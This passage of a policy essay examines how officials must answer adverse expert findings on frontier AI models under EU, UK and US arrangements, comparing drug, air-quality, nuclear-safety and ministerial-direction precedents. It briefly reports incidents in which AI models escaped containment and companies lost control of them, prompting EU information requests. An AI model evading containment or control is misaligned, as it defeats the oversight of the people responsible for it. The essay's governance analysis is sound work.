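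The two weeks start only when the alert is complete, and the AI Office can delay that by asking for more information. If it asks on day 13 and the panel answers on day 20, the deadline moves to day 34. The regulation sets no limit on further requests.

The AI Office does not have to give the panel or the public reasons for closing an alert, even one backed by 31 members. With the support of 20 members, a third of the panel, the panel can also ask the Commission to obtain documents from a company. Although these requests are less serious than alerts, the AI Office must tell the panel why it refuses one. It must also report regularly on the requests to the AI Board, which represents the member states. The AI Office has to inform the Board of the measures it takes after an alert, but it does not have to report the alerts it closes.

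The EU's general duty to give reasons for decisions might fill this gap, though it is doubtful whether closing an alert counts as such a decision. The panel could also point to Recital 163, one of the explanatory paragraphs that precede the Act's binding articles, which describes alerts as ones that "trigger follow-ups, such as investigations" (copy published by Mishcon de Reya). Under Article 90, however, the Commission only "may" use its powers, and courts normally follow the article where the two differ. The panel could therefore use the recital to embarrass a Commission that does nothing, but probably not to force it to act.

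An official who wants neither to close an alert nor to do much about it can simply send the company a letter asking for information. The letter counts as a measure, and the regulation does not say what must happen after the company replies. The Board would at least know that the AI Office had taken a step, and could ask about the result.

It would also be hard to find out who had made the decision. The regulation assigns it to the AI Office without specifying which official makes it. Under the Act's definitions, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 90*, any reference to the AI Office means the Commission. The European Parliament could question Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, but she might not have seen the alert.

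The panel depends on the Commission in other ways too. The Commission appoints its members and can dismiss those who break the rules on independence or confidentiality. The AI Office helps run the panel's secretariat, which must agree to the panel's rules of procedure. Members can prepare an alert on their own initiative, and 31 of them can send one, but the Commission pays them only for tasks that the AI Office has requested. They would therefore be working unpaid on a warning that the Commission may not want.

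### What the Commission has done since August 2026

The Commission's powers over developers of general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2026. It sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August, as described in Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Some of the requests concerned safety, security and outside evaluation. Others went to more than 30 companies that had not published proper summaries of their training data. If the answers are inadequate, the Commission can then evaluate a model itself.

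On 9 October, the AI Act scientific panel held a special meeting about incidents in which companies had lost control of their models. It then contributed questions to the AI Office's requests to OpenAI and Anthropic, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. The AI Office asked the companies about every case in which a model had escaped containment, whether any had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed in response.

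No qualified alert appears to be on the public record as of early December 2026. The Commission's 25 November account of the panel's work does not mention one, which is weak evidence that the panel has never sent one. Alerts have been possible for only four months, and the panel first met in person on 23 November. The Commission must publish the panel's opinions and recommendations unless they would reveal business secrets or harm the EU's strategic interests. It is unclear whether an alert counts as an opinion or recommendation, and the duty does not cover the AI Office's response.

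The panel may also have helped more by contributing questions than by issuing an alert, because the AI Office was already willing to investigate. An alert matters more when the two disagree, which they have not done publicly.

Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) describes doubts about whether the AI Act applies to models that escape from a test. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used only for research and development before they are put on the market. If the panel sent an alert about such a model, the AI Office might close it for lack of jurisdiction even if it agreed with the science. The Office would not have to give its reasons, so outsiders would not know whether it had rejected the science or lacked jurisdiction. A short statement of the reasons would help the Commission as much as the panel, since people may otherwise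 assume that the Commission ignored a sound warning.

Officials may also fail to act because they lack resources. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports criticism within the EU of the pace and resourcing of enforcement. The Commission does not expect to have a dedicated capacity for evaluating advanced models' cybersecurity risks until 2027, according to The Brussels Times' *EU action plan targets AI misuse*. Until then, an official who doubts an alert about cyberattacks may find it hard to check.

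### A British minister with an adverse finding

The AI Security Institute is part of the British government, but it has no statutory power to demand a model or stop a release. It tests what companies choose to give it. In September 2026, Anthropic decided not to submit Claude Mythos 5.1 for testing before release. *AI Round-Up* (2026), by the law firm Fladgate, calls this a first for a major model and an illustration of the limits of the voluntary approach.

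Suppose the institute does get access, and tells a minister on Monday that a model due out on Friday can help an untrained person shut down a hospital's computers. The minister can ask the company to wait, warn hospitals or tell the public, but no AI-specific law lets him order the company to hold the model back. If the company releases it and someone uses it to attack a hospital, the release was the company's decision. The minister didn't override the institute, because he had no authority over the release.

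The minister still has to answer for what he did between Monday and Friday. "I had no choice" is a better excuse for him than for most officials, but it covers only the release, not any failure to call the company or warn the hospitals. Parliament could question him about this if it knew about Monday's warning. But the government's principles on scientific advice don't cover its own scientists, so a minister could keep quiet about an adverse finding from the institute without breaching even the soft duty to explain in those principles.

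Ministers are also responsible for leaving the institute without powers. In September Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called the existing legal framework "patchy and confused". It recommended putting the institute on a statutory footing and creating an independent body to oversee AI. The government can be held accountable for how it responds to those recommendations, whatever happens with any particular model.

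Putting the institute on a statutory footing could mean two things. Parliament might require companies to submit their models but let the companies decide whether to release them. The institute would then see every important model, and ministers would receive more bad news they could do little about. Or Parliament might also give a minister the power to block a release. A minister who did nothing would then be deciding to let the release go ahead, and would have to answer for the harm much as the chief executive does. This may be one reason ministers would be reluctant to ask for the power.

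The voluntary system also gives the institute a reason to be tactful. If it publishes a damaging report on one model, the company can refuse to hand over the next. There is no sign that Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 for this reason, but the institute's staff must know that a company could. A tactful report could easily lead a minister to underestimate the danger.

### Who is responsible in the United States

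CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department's standards agency and began in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute. It tests models under voluntary agreements with developers, an arrangement that President Trump's executive order on AI did not change. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that in June Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wanted the order to go further and require testing for risks such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control. No public rule appears to name the official who must read an adverse finding from CAISI or to set a deadline for that official's response.

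In October Trump created another body, the Super Intelligence Force. Gizmodo's *Trump Names National Intelligence Director as New 'Super Intelligence' Czar* (2026) reports that Jay Clayton will lead it. On 9 October the force said that developers must report security incidents involving their models. Putting one person in charge may not have made it easier to know whom to hold to account, because the Federal Trade Commission was already investigating OpenAI, and the Office of the National Cyber Director, a White House office, was reportedly telling companies which foreign testers could see their models.

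The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, complains that no agency is clearly responsible for judging whether companies have kept their commitments, including those in the voluntary White House accord of September, and that no thresholds define when a company has failed. The executive can punish a company or keep a model off the market without publishing its reasons, and the company cannot appeal. The institute cites export controls that the administration imposed on a leading AI company earlier in 2026 with "little to no justification". Emil Michael, the Force's vice-chair, has said the government would probably use them again on a company that did not "cooperate". The institute fears that a president could use the same powers against a company whose chatbot he considered too "woke".

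A company can sue even though the executive need not publish its reasons, and a judge may order the government to produce them. The claim that companies cannot turn to the courts is therefore overstated, though it is closer to the truth for export controls. Congress exempted most export control decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act, the law that companies normally use to challenge an agency, which leaves them mainly with constitutional arguments.

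The Cato Institute mostly worries that the government will block too many releases, but the lack of published reasons equally protects a government that allows dangerous ones. If CAISI found a serious danger and the White House decided that staying ahead of China mattered more, the company could release the model and truthfully say that the government had tested it, and the public would not see the finding or the trade-off.

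There is still a good case for executive discretion. AI models change quickly, but political institutions, as Amodei argues in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, are slow to act. A threshold Congress sets this year might be useless by next year, and a precise public threshold would show companies how to stay just below it. Officials may also have to act within hours on secret intelligence.

These reasons justify explaining a decision later or in secret, but not leaving it unexplained. Congress could require the president to send a classified statement of reasons to one of its committees within 30 days, while leaving his discretion intact. To be useful, the rule would have to cover decisions to leave a model alone after an adverse finding as well as decisions to block one.

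### The dispute over British access

On 22 September 2026, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026), Politico reported two days later that the White House had asked both companies not to share new models with the British institute until US authorities had tested them. Politico traced the request to the Office of the National Cyber Director. An unnamed senior US official defended the request on the grounds that "they're American companies" and said this was US policy for every new frontier model.

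There is a reasonable case for asking the British institute to wait. A new model may be able to find security flaws that nobody has fixed, and a government might want to deal with those in its own systems before other countries see the model. But the institute had typically tested models before their release, and if the US review lasts until the launch, or close to it, waiting would leave too little time to do that.

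On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had changed its mind and that companies could again give the institute early access. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), a Reuters story, says that representatives of Trump and the two companies did not immediately respond to questions. The evidence for both the request and its reversal therefore comes from press reports, although the official's comment to Politico nearly confirms the request.

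If the reports are right, officials in Washington controlled for several weeks whether a British minister would receive any advice. This was more effective than overriding the institute, because there was no finding to reject, publish or leak. A rule requiring British ministers to explain why they rejected advice would not have helped, since they had not rejected any.

It is also hard to say who was accountable. The White House could say it had only made a request, and the companies could say they had complied with their own government. Neither had to answer to Parliament, although British users faced whatever risk the missing tests might have found. A select committee could have invited the companies' executives to explain, as one did in October over other matters, but it had no authority over the Office of the National Cyber Director.

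A British law requiring companies to submit their models before selling them in the country would have made the request harder to follow. It would also have forced them to choose between two governments, and a company that sided with Washington might have delayed its British launch. British users would then have waited longer for the product, but they would not have used one that the institute had been unable to test.

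### Amodei's proposal for a power to block

In a second part of his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 30 November 2026, Amodei proposed five rules for US legislation. One would give the government a power it currently uses, if at all, through informal pressure or export controls. He called the text "an early outline", according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*.

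The first rule would require companies to assess the risks of a new frontier model before training it, using it internally or releasing it. The second would require tests by government agencies or government-licensed outside organisations. According to Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile commentary, the government could then block a model's release, or its internal training and use, if the risk was unacceptable, but it would have to follow a defined administrative process.

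Under the other rules, evaluators would work inside the companies with access like an employee's, and a company would wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to improve future ones. The government could also stop training or deployment when a model's capabilities passed certain limits without a matching improvement in safeguards. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), a Greek account, adds that companies would remain liable for harm even if they had followed the new rules, so they could not use the government's approval as a complete defence.

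A defined process with written reasons and an appeal would answer much of the Cato Institute's complaint, because a company would know why the government had blocked its model and could dispute the decision. In June, Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* supported a government power to stop or discourage the release of models that carry a serious risk of catastrophe, but warned against making that power too broad.

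Politico obtained a confidential draft of Anthropic's proposed legislation in October. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) reports that the draft would allow a model to be blocked only if it threatened more than $1bn in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. A limit on the size of the harm leaves open how likely the harm must be. A hypothetical model with a 1% chance of causing $10bn of harm is ten times over the limit if only the size counts. If an official multiplies the size by the probability, the expected harm is $100m, a tenth of the limit. An official who wanted to avoid a fight with a company could choose the second reading, so the law would need to specify which one applies.

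The proposal has critics on several sides, and Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, describes its reception outside Anthropic as "chilly". Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman, says AI too powerful for humans to control should be banned, and has a bill with Senator Bernie Sanders to ban it. Amodei replies in the essay that stopping or pausing development is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build the technology first. Casar's ban would leave officials less discretion than a power to block models case by case, but someone would still have to decide which models were too powerful.

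David Sacks made the opposite objection in August, when he attacked an earlier plan for federal testing, which he attributed to Amodei and others, as a "DMV for AI", after the American offices where drivers queue for their licences. Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026) reports his predictions that models would wait in line to be tested, that China would win, and that established companies would capture the regulator. The queue is a real problem, because Anthropic and OpenAI launched three models on one day in September, and a small agency could not have examined them all thoroughly in a week.

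A deadline would shorten the queue, but Congress would have to decide what happens when the agency misses it. If the company may then release the model, an overworked or timid official can approve it without signing anything. If the company must keep waiting, a slow agency can block a useful model in the same way. Congress could limit both problems by requiring a named official to sign a decision by the deadline, even if only to extend the review for a stated reason.

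Hot Air mainly objects that the testers would not be independent, claiming that Anthropic, its investors and people close to Amodei control the organisations that would do the work. That goes too far, because funding and friendships do not amount to control, but the concern is legitimate. A licensed tester that hopes for a company's next contract has a reason to be lenient, and one with ties to Anthropic might be stricter with OpenAI. Congress could bar testers from having financial links with developers, much as the EU does for its panel. That would leave fewer eligible experts, because many have worked for these companies or taken money from them.

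The administrative process, as these accounts describe it, applies when the government wants to block a model. It protects the company, which would have good reason to challenge a block. It does less for the public when a tester reports an unacceptable risk and an official decides not to block the model. The company won't appeal that decision, and the people at risk may never hear of the report. To make the official accountable to them, the law would also have to require the official to explain in writing why a model wasn't blocked after an adverse finding, and to send a copy to a body outside the agency.

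## Duties to answer a rejected recommendation in writing

Governments already require decision-makers in several fields other than AI to answer a panel whose advice they reject. The rules differ in what triggers the duty, how long the decision-maker has to answer, what the answer must contain, who reads it, and what happens if it is missing or poor. The table lists five of these rules, starting with the one that makes it easiest to reject advice without leaving an answer an outsider could find.

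| Arrangement | Trigger | Deadline | Document | Reader | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK scientific advice | A policy that conflicts with a committee's advice | None | A public explanation in any form | The committee and the public | None, though the committee can complain to senior scientific advisers |
| US drug approvals | Any panel recommendation, followed or not | 90 days | A record of the decision and its rationale | Mainly the drug's maker | None for departing from the vote |
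| US air quality | A rule that differs in an important respect from the committee's advice | Publication of the proposed rule, and again of the final one | An explanation of the differences | The public and the courts | A court can send the rule back |
| US nuclear weapons sites | Every recommendation | 45 days, then 30 more after a rejection and the board's reply | A published answer, then a final decision with reasons | The board, the public and Congress | Questions from Congress |
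| UK ministerial directions | A senior official's objection to spending | Before the spending | The official's objection and the minister's order | Auditors and Parliament | The minister answers to Parliament |

These duties would rank differently under a different test. The air quality rule probably does the most to improve the reasons given, because it gives courts the clearest power to reject an inadequate answer. Ministerial directions show most clearly who made the decision.

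### The British convention after David Nutt

Britain's rules on scientific advice grew out of two disputes between ministers and experts. In the first, ministers discounted expert advice that BSE, or mad cow disease, might spread from cattle to humans. The official inquiry later recommended that expert committees publish their advice and reasoning. Gossop and Hall (2009) recalled this dispute in *Clashes between the government and its expert advisers* when the second broke out, over David Nutt.

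In October 2009 the Home Secretary, Alan Johnson, dismissed Nutt as chair of the Advisory Council on the Misuse of Drugs. The government had moved cannabis into a more serious legal class against the council's advice, and Nutt had kept criticising its drug policy in public. Gossop and Hall point out that ministers had no obligation to accept their experts' advice, so the override itself broke no rule. But when a minister doesn't have to answer advice in writing, the adviser may be the only person who will tell the public that the minister rejected it, and the dismissal could discourage other advisers from doing so.

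Scientists led by the campaign group Sense about Science then sent the government draft principles. The science minister, Lord Drayson, met scientists and published the government's own version, which the British Ecological Society's *Principles on Scientific Advice to Government Published* reproduces. That version said the government and its advisers were to "work together to reach a shared position". This would have been a bad rule, because a committee that has to agree its position with the minister has little independent advice left for him to reject. The government dropped it from the final text of March 2010 and added that ministers should explain their reasons publicly and represent the evidence accurately when they do. But it also weakened its earlier "will explain" to "should explain".

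A House of Commons committee wanted the government to reject an expert committee's assessment of the scientific evidence only in "exceptional circumstances", and to give the expert committee's chair its reasons in writing. The limit applied only to the evidence, so a minister could still have accepted the science and decided against the policy on other grounds. The government offered a meeting with the chair instead of a letter. A meeting may be more likely to change the minister's mind, but unless somebody publishes a note of it, outsiders can't use it to find out years later why the minister rejected the assessment.

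The UK government's *Code of Practice for Scientific Advisory Committees and Councils* (2021, last updated March 2024) sets out what a committee can do when a decision does not seem to reflect its advice. The chair should first check with the department's policy officials that they considered and understood the advice. A chair who still has reservations should go to the department's chief scientific adviser. In a complex or high-impact case, the department's top official and the Government Chief Scientific Adviser may join the discussion. If they can't agree, the chair should be able to explain the advice in public, and both sides "should endeavour to explain the rationale behind their views".

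No one has to write to the committee at any stage, and none of the stages has a deadline. A minister could announce the decision while the chair was still waiting for an appointment with the chief scientific adviser. The code is also only guidance, though the government expects committees and departments to follow it where they can.

The code's rules for preserving the advice are much stronger. Committees should give their advice in writing, normally publish it when they deliver it, and record minority positions. If a minister attends a meeting, the published minutes should show what he contributed. A committee can also set out the risk of not following its advice, which would make it harder for a minister to claim later that he didn't know. A department should not make announcements on subjects related to the advice without clearance from the chair and members. At L'Aquila, a rule like that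 would have given the scientists a chance to stop De Bernardinis from attributing his reassurance to them.

Some ministers avoid the duty to explain a rejection by claiming to follow the science. In a House of Lords debate (Hansard, *Chief Scientific Advisers*, 2012), the scientist Lord Krebs complained that the farming minister had said the science supported killing badgers to control tuberculosis in cattle. Krebs said the overwhelming majority of experts had concluded that killing badgers would have a small benefit at best. He accepted that ministers may override scientific evidence, but wanted them to admit it and explain why. The best protection is probably for the committee to publish its own conclusions in words that a journalist can compare with the minister's.

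The principles also leave out scientists the government employs. The government had refused to write guidelines for departmental chief scientific advisers who disagree with policy, because it thought this was "not a significant problem". Lord Jenkin disagreed and told the Lords about David MacKay, the energy department's chief scientific adviser. MacKay had given a parliamentary committee his own views on nuclear research, which made a colleague's evidence look weak. By Jenkin's account, the department's top official then reprimanded MacKay. MacKay later told another inquiry that he now shared his franker views only inside the department, where he felt ministers listened to him.

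He may have been right that private persuasion let him change more decisions. But when it fails, nobody outside learns that the adviser objected. Scientists at the AI Security Institute are in much the same position.

### Advisory votes on drugs

American drug regulation is more open about the advice, which the panel usually gives by voting at a public meeting. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can ask a committee of outside experts whether to approve a new drug, but the vote does not bind it. Federal law gives the responsible official 90 days after the recommendation to tell those affected, mainly the drug's maker, what the agency has decided or why it has not decided. The official must also document the reasons for a decision. These duties are the same whether or not the agency follows the vote, and the notice is not meant for the panel.

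Daval, Teng and colleagues (2023), in *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making*, reviewed all 409 meetings of the FDA's human drug committees from 2010 to 2021. They could compare 298 votes with the agency's later actions. By November 2022, the FDA had acted in line with 262 of those votes, or 88%. The figures for new drugs depend heavily on when they are measured.

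| Committee's vote on a new drug | FDA in line with the vote after one year | FDA in line with the vote by November 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| For approval | 127 of 149 (85%) | 142 of 147 (97%) |
| Against approval | 58 of 66 (88%) | 40 of 60 (67%) |

The totals in the last column are smaller because the researchers left out eight votes that a later vote on the same drug had replaced.

By 2022 the agency seemed much more willing to overrule a "no" vote than a "yes" vote, partly because a company can keep running trials and apply again. Approvals therefore accumulate over the years after both kinds of vote, so the agency appears to follow "yes" votes more often and "no" votes less often as time passes. At most eight of the 20 approvals that followed a negative vote came within a year of it. Among the drugs that won approval, the median wait was 74 days after a positive vote and 700 days after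 a negative one. Daval and colleagues note that a late approval may not be an override, since the agency may have had evidence that the panel never saw. But the agency rarely called the panel back to review that evidence, so outsiders can't tell whether the panel would have changed its mind.

In clearer cases, committees voted that the agency should wait for trial results before approving the drugs selinexor and olaparib, but it approved both without waiting. The agency has also been more cautious than its advisers, asking a company to withdraw two uses of the cancer drug atezolizumab after a committee voted to keep them. A duty to explain should cover both kinds of decision, because patients who lose a useful drug are also owed a reason.

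An agreement rate of 88% does not show that the advice made a difference. Daval and colleagues suggest that the panels may persuade the agency or may just predict what it would have done anyway. The agency might also arrange a panel in a way that favours the answer it wants.

The FDA asks its advisory committees for advice less often than it used to. The committees met 50 times in 2012 and 18 times in each of 2020 and 2021. An earlier study that Daval and colleagues cite found that committees reviewed more than half of new drugs before approval in 2010, and 6% in 2021. In one case the agency authorised a third dose of Pfizer's COVID-19 vaccine for the general population without going back to the committee that had declined to endorse it a few months before. The decline happened without a strict duty to answer the panels, but such a duty could well make it worse unless the law also specifies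 when the agency must consult them.

Answering in writing would take little work. Over 12 years the agency departed from 36 of the 298 votes, so a rule requiring a letter to the panel each time would have produced about three letters a year.

### The aducanumab memo

The FDA did write to its panel in the heavily disputed case of aducanumab, Biogen's treatment for Alzheimer's disease. The panel met on 6 November 2020 to consider the drug, after two large trials had given conflicting results. The agency asked whether it was reasonable to treat the more favourable trial, Study 302, as the primary evidence that the drug worked. Ten members said no and one was uncertain.

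The agency approved the drug anyway on 7 June 2021. Billy Dunn, who ran the agency's Office of Neuroscience, explained why in a memo to the panel's chair the same day, *Accelerated Approval of Aducanumab NDA for Alzheimer's disease* (Dunn, 2021). He wrote that after the vote the staff had considered a different legal route called accelerated approval. It lets the agency approve a drug for a serious disease because of its effect on a surrogate endpoint, a measurement that is reasonably likely to predict a benefit to patients. Aducanumab reduces amyloid plaques, the protein deposits found in the brains of people with Alzheimer's. The agency accepted this reduction as a surrogate endpoint and required a further trial to confirm the benefit.

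The memo has strengths as an answer to a panel. A named official signed it on the day of the decision, reported the vote accurately and said what had changed since. But he conceded that the panel had not directly discussed accelerated approval. According to RAPS's *FDA approves aducanumab for use in Alzheimer’s disease*, Dunn had told the November meeting that the agency was "not using the amyloid as a surrogate for efficacy". The agency therefore approved the drug on grounds the panel had not been asked to assess.

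The agency could say that it never overrode the panel, because it accepted the doubts about Study 302 and relied on different evidence. But *Lessons Learned from Approval of Aducanumab for Alzheimer’s Disease* recounts that three members had resigned by September, some of them complaining that the process "made a mockery" of the committee's role. The agency had seven months to ask the panel about amyloid. I think a duty to explain should require a decision-maker who wants to reject advice on a ground the panel has not considered to put that ground to the panel first, unless there is no time.

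Dunn also wrote that patients, families and doctors would ultimately decide whether to use the drug. This is true of each prescription, but they had that choice only because the agency had approved the drug, and they would naturally take the approval as evidence that it worked.

The memo left out much that a forum would want to know. Two congressional committees investigated and found that the agency's staff and Biogen had been in contact at least 115 times, and that the agency had not followed its own rules for documenting these contacts. House Oversight Committee Democrats (2022) published the findings in December 2022, about 18 months after the approval. Congress obtained the documents by requesting them. Written reasons rarely include facts that embarrass the writer, so a forum also needs access to the files.

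The agency gave Biogen up to nine years to complete the confirmatory trial. The drug left the market in 2024, according to *The many meanings of Alzheimer’s disease and why they matter*. Its withdrawal doesn't prove that the panel was right, because companies also withdraw drugs for commercial reasons.

### Air quality and the courts

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has less freedom than the FDA to avoid its advisers. The Clean Air Scientific Advisory Committee, whose seven members the head of the EPA appoints, must review the national air quality standards every five years and recommend any changes. If the EPA then proposes or adopts a rule that "differs in any important respect" from the recommendations, the Clean Air Act requires it to publish its reasons. The 2026 ruling in *Commonwealth of Kentucky v. Environmental Protection Agency*, available on FindLaw, quotes this wording.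 Because the duty covers the proposal as well as the final rule, critics can challenge the reasons while the rule can still change.

In 2006 the EPA reviewed its limits on fine particles, which are at most 2.5 micrometres across, and kept the annual limit at 15 micrograms per cubic metre of air. Legal Planet's *Another posthumous loss for the Bush EPA* (2009) says the agency's staff and scientific advisers had both recommended a limit between 13 and 14. Several states and environmental groups sued.

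The case went to the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit. In *American Farm Bureau Federation v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2009), the judges said they give the agency an "extreme degree of deference" when it evaluates scientific data. They check whether it has examined the relevant data and adequately explained its decision. The agency failed even this lenient test because it had not adequately explained why a limit of 15 would protect the public, including vulnerable groups, with a margin of safety. Studies had linked short-term exposure to early deaths and long-term exposure to illness.

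Legal Planet's *The importance of outside advisors and career staff* (2009) quotes the court's conclusion that the agency had "failed adequately to explain its reason for not accepting" the committee's recommendations. It says the judges repeatedly stressed that the agency's own staff had agreed with the committee. A decision-maker has more to explain when two groups of advisers separately reach the same view.

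The judges only had to read the agency's reasons and check whether they dealt with the evidence against its decision. They did not have to decide whether the right limit was 13, 14 or 15, which they could not have done well. The main attraction of a duty to explain is that it lets people without scientific training hold a scientific agency to account. But the remedy was slow. The court sent the limit back to the agency without setting a new one, and the agency did not lower it to 12 until December 2012.

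The committee's advice carried less weight in the D.C. Circuit's *State of Mississippi v. EPA* (2013). The committee had recommended a main ozone limit between 0.060 and 0.070 parts per million, but the court upheld the agency's limit of 0.075. If the committee had made a scientific finding that people were likely to suffer harm at 0.070, the agency would have had to give a scientific answer. But the committee had not made clear whether its range rested on such a finding or on a judgment about how cautious to be, and Congress left that judgment to the agency.

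This is another reason for a panel to keep its evidence separate from its recommendation. If the panel mixes them, a decision-maker can reject both with a general remark about policy.

The agency did lose on its separate ozone limit for protecting public welfare, which includes crops. It had never determined what level of protection was needed, so no one had a standard for checking the limit it chose.

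The 2026 ruling shows two ways around the duty. When the agency reviewed the fine-particle limit in 2020, the committee could not agree on whether to keep it at 12. The head of the agency kept it, largely for the same reasons as the members who supported keeping it. A divided panel leaves a decision-maker almost free, because he can say that he agrees with some of his advisers. Under President Biden, a new head of the agency replaced the committee's members in 2021. The new committee agreed that 12 was too high. Most of its members wanted a limit between 8 and 10, and in 2024 the agency chose 9. Neither administration had to explain its choice of members as a departure from advice, although that choice may have influenced the advice more than anything else.

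After Donald Trump returned to office, the agency first said it would write a new rule. In November 2025 it instead asked the court to strike down the limit of 9, arguing that it had exceeded its legal powers and should have considered costs. If the court had agreed, the limit would presumably have gone back to 12, which the whole committee thought too high. Without a new rule, the agency would not have had to explain why it disagreed with the committee. The court refused because it found no merit in the legal arguments, but if the law had been worded differently, it might have had no ground to refuse.

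### A second round at the nuclear weapons sites

The Clean Air Act gives the committee no formal right to reply to the agency's reasons. Congress did give that right to the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, an independent federal body that reviews safety at the sites where the Energy Department makes, maintains and dismantles nuclear weapons. The board cannot give the department orders. Its influence comes from a procedure in the Atomic Energy Act.

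Suppose the board finds that a fire in a building that holds plutonium could spread radioactive dust, and recommends new fire barriers. It sends a draft to the Energy Secretary for comment and then publishes the recommendation. The Secretary has 45 days to accept or reject it, wholly or in part, and the board can allow up to 45 more. The Secretary must answer in writing and publish the answer for public comment.

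If the Secretary accepts a recommendation, the department has to send the board a plan, normally within 90 days. It should then finish the work within a year or tell Congress why it needs longer. If the Secretary rejects any part, the board must reaffirm or revise the recommendation. The Secretary then has 30 days to make a final decision, publish it with reasons, and report in writing to the congressional committees that oversee and fund the department. If the board believes the danger is imminent or severe, the President decides instead.

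The second round is valuable because either side may be wrong at first. The Secretary might reply that the new barriers would block an escape route the board had overlooked, and the board could then suggest a different design. If the board instead reaffirms its advice, the Secretary can override it only by rejecting it again after reading the board's reply. Anyone investigating a later fire can then see what each side said about the point in dispute. The EU's scientific panel has no such second round because the AI Office can close an alert without giving the panel any reasons to respond to.

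One weakness is that accepting a recommendation is much less trouble than rejecting it. A Secretary who dislikes the fire barriers can accept the recommendation, send a vague plan and report delays every year. Congress partly foresaw this, and requires the Secretary to tell it and the President if he later finds that the work is impracticable because of the budget or would affect the supply of weapons. But Congress also wants the weapons and controls the budget, so its committees may sympathise with him. No court routinely checks his reasons as the D.C. Circuit checks the EPA's.

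### Orders from British ministers

In all these arrangements, the decision-maker's side writes the answer. In Britain, the official who objects to spending the money starts the process for a ministerial direction, and can wait for the minister's signature before spending it.

Each government department has an accounting officer, usually its most senior civil servant, who is personally responsible to Parliament for how the department spends. According to Grant and Blick, two academics at King's College London, an accounting officer who objects to a minister's spending plan puts the objections in writing. If the minister insists, the officer asks for a written instruction and must tell the comptroller and auditor general, who audits government spending for Parliament. The officer then carries out the order, and the minister has to defend it.

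The accounting officer can ask for a direction if a spending proposal would exceed the department's legal powers, fall short of high standards of public conduct, cost more than an alternative, or be hard to carry out. No law requires directions, but the practice comes from an 1866 Act that made accounting officers responsible for spending.

Directions used to be rare, averaging between two and three a year from 1990 until Boris Johnson became prime minister in July 2019. Grant and Blick, writing during the pandemic, counted 89 since 1990, of which 17 came after Johnson took office. All but three of those 17 concerned the pandemic. Officials had to approve enormous schemes within days, often without evidence that they were worth the money, and a direction let them go ahead honestly, so the increase need not mean that ministers had become reckless.

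A direction makes clear to outsiders who decided and what the official advised. The minister's reasons may be brief, because the minister only has to order the official to proceed. The official's letter partly makes up for this by identifying the objection the minister overruled.

The Eat Out to Help Out scheme shows how narrow the practice is. In August 2020 the government paid half the price of restaurant meals, up to £10 a person, from Monday to Wednesday. The responsible official asked for a direction, and the Chancellor, Rishi Sunak, gave one. As Grant and Blick point out, the official's concern was value for money. The direction did not address infection, which was the main danger in filling restaurants during a pandemic. The papers show that Sunak took responsibility for possibly wasting public money, but not for the health risk.

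Grant and Blick propose to extend directions to scientific advice. If the government went against the advice of the Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies, the chief medical officer or the chief scientific adviser could ask the minister for a written order. They argue that this would protect the integrity of advisers who are also civil servants and put responsibility with the politicians. The change would also give employed scientists a formal way to object, which the 2010 principles do not.

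The proposal has a practical difficulty. An accounting officer can hold back a payment until the minister signs, but a minister who wants to reopen restaurants doesn't need the chief scientific adviser to do anything. To give the adviser's request the same force, the government would need to bar the department from acting until it has either the adviser's agreement or the minister's order. This rule would let the adviser briefly delay a decision, but it need not slow an emergency response much, since a minister can sign a letter in minutes.

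Deciding when the minister has gone against the advice would be harder. Scientific advisers often give a range of estimates or several options, and a minister may adopt half of one. Advisers might constantly ask for directions to protect themselves, or, like MacKay, never ask because they prefer to keep the minister's confidence. An accounting officer has a strong reason to speak up, because Parliament will otherwise question him about the waste. A scientific adviser would need a similar reason, such as having to tell a parliamentary committee why he had not asked.

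Even the extended version might not have covered Eat Out to Help Out, because an adviser can't ask for a direction on a plan they haven't seen. Patrick Vallance, then the chief scientific adviser, later told the official COVID-19 inquiry that he had not seen the scheme before the government announced it.

I still support the proposal for cases in which advisers have recommended one clear action in writing. It also suits AI companies quite well in such cases. The chair of OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group could ask for a signed order before staff released a model against the group's advice, and send the order and the advice to the board's safety committee. This would delay the release by perhaps an hour.

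### Whether written reasons turn into formulas

People who often have to give reasons may learn to write paragraphs that satisfy the rule but explain nothing. Decades of company law provide a test of this. Under a rule lawyers call "comply or explain", companies listed in London must follow the provisions of a corporate governance code, on matters such as independent directors, or explain to shareholders why they have not.

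The economists Sridhar Arcot, Valentina Bruno and Antoine Faure-Grimaud studied 245 British companies between 1998 and 2004. Compliance rose over the period, but companies that departed from the code often gave standard explanations with little information. Shareholders were supposed to judge these explanations and could vote against the directors, but a shareholder with a small stake has little to gain from studying them, especially when the share price is rising.

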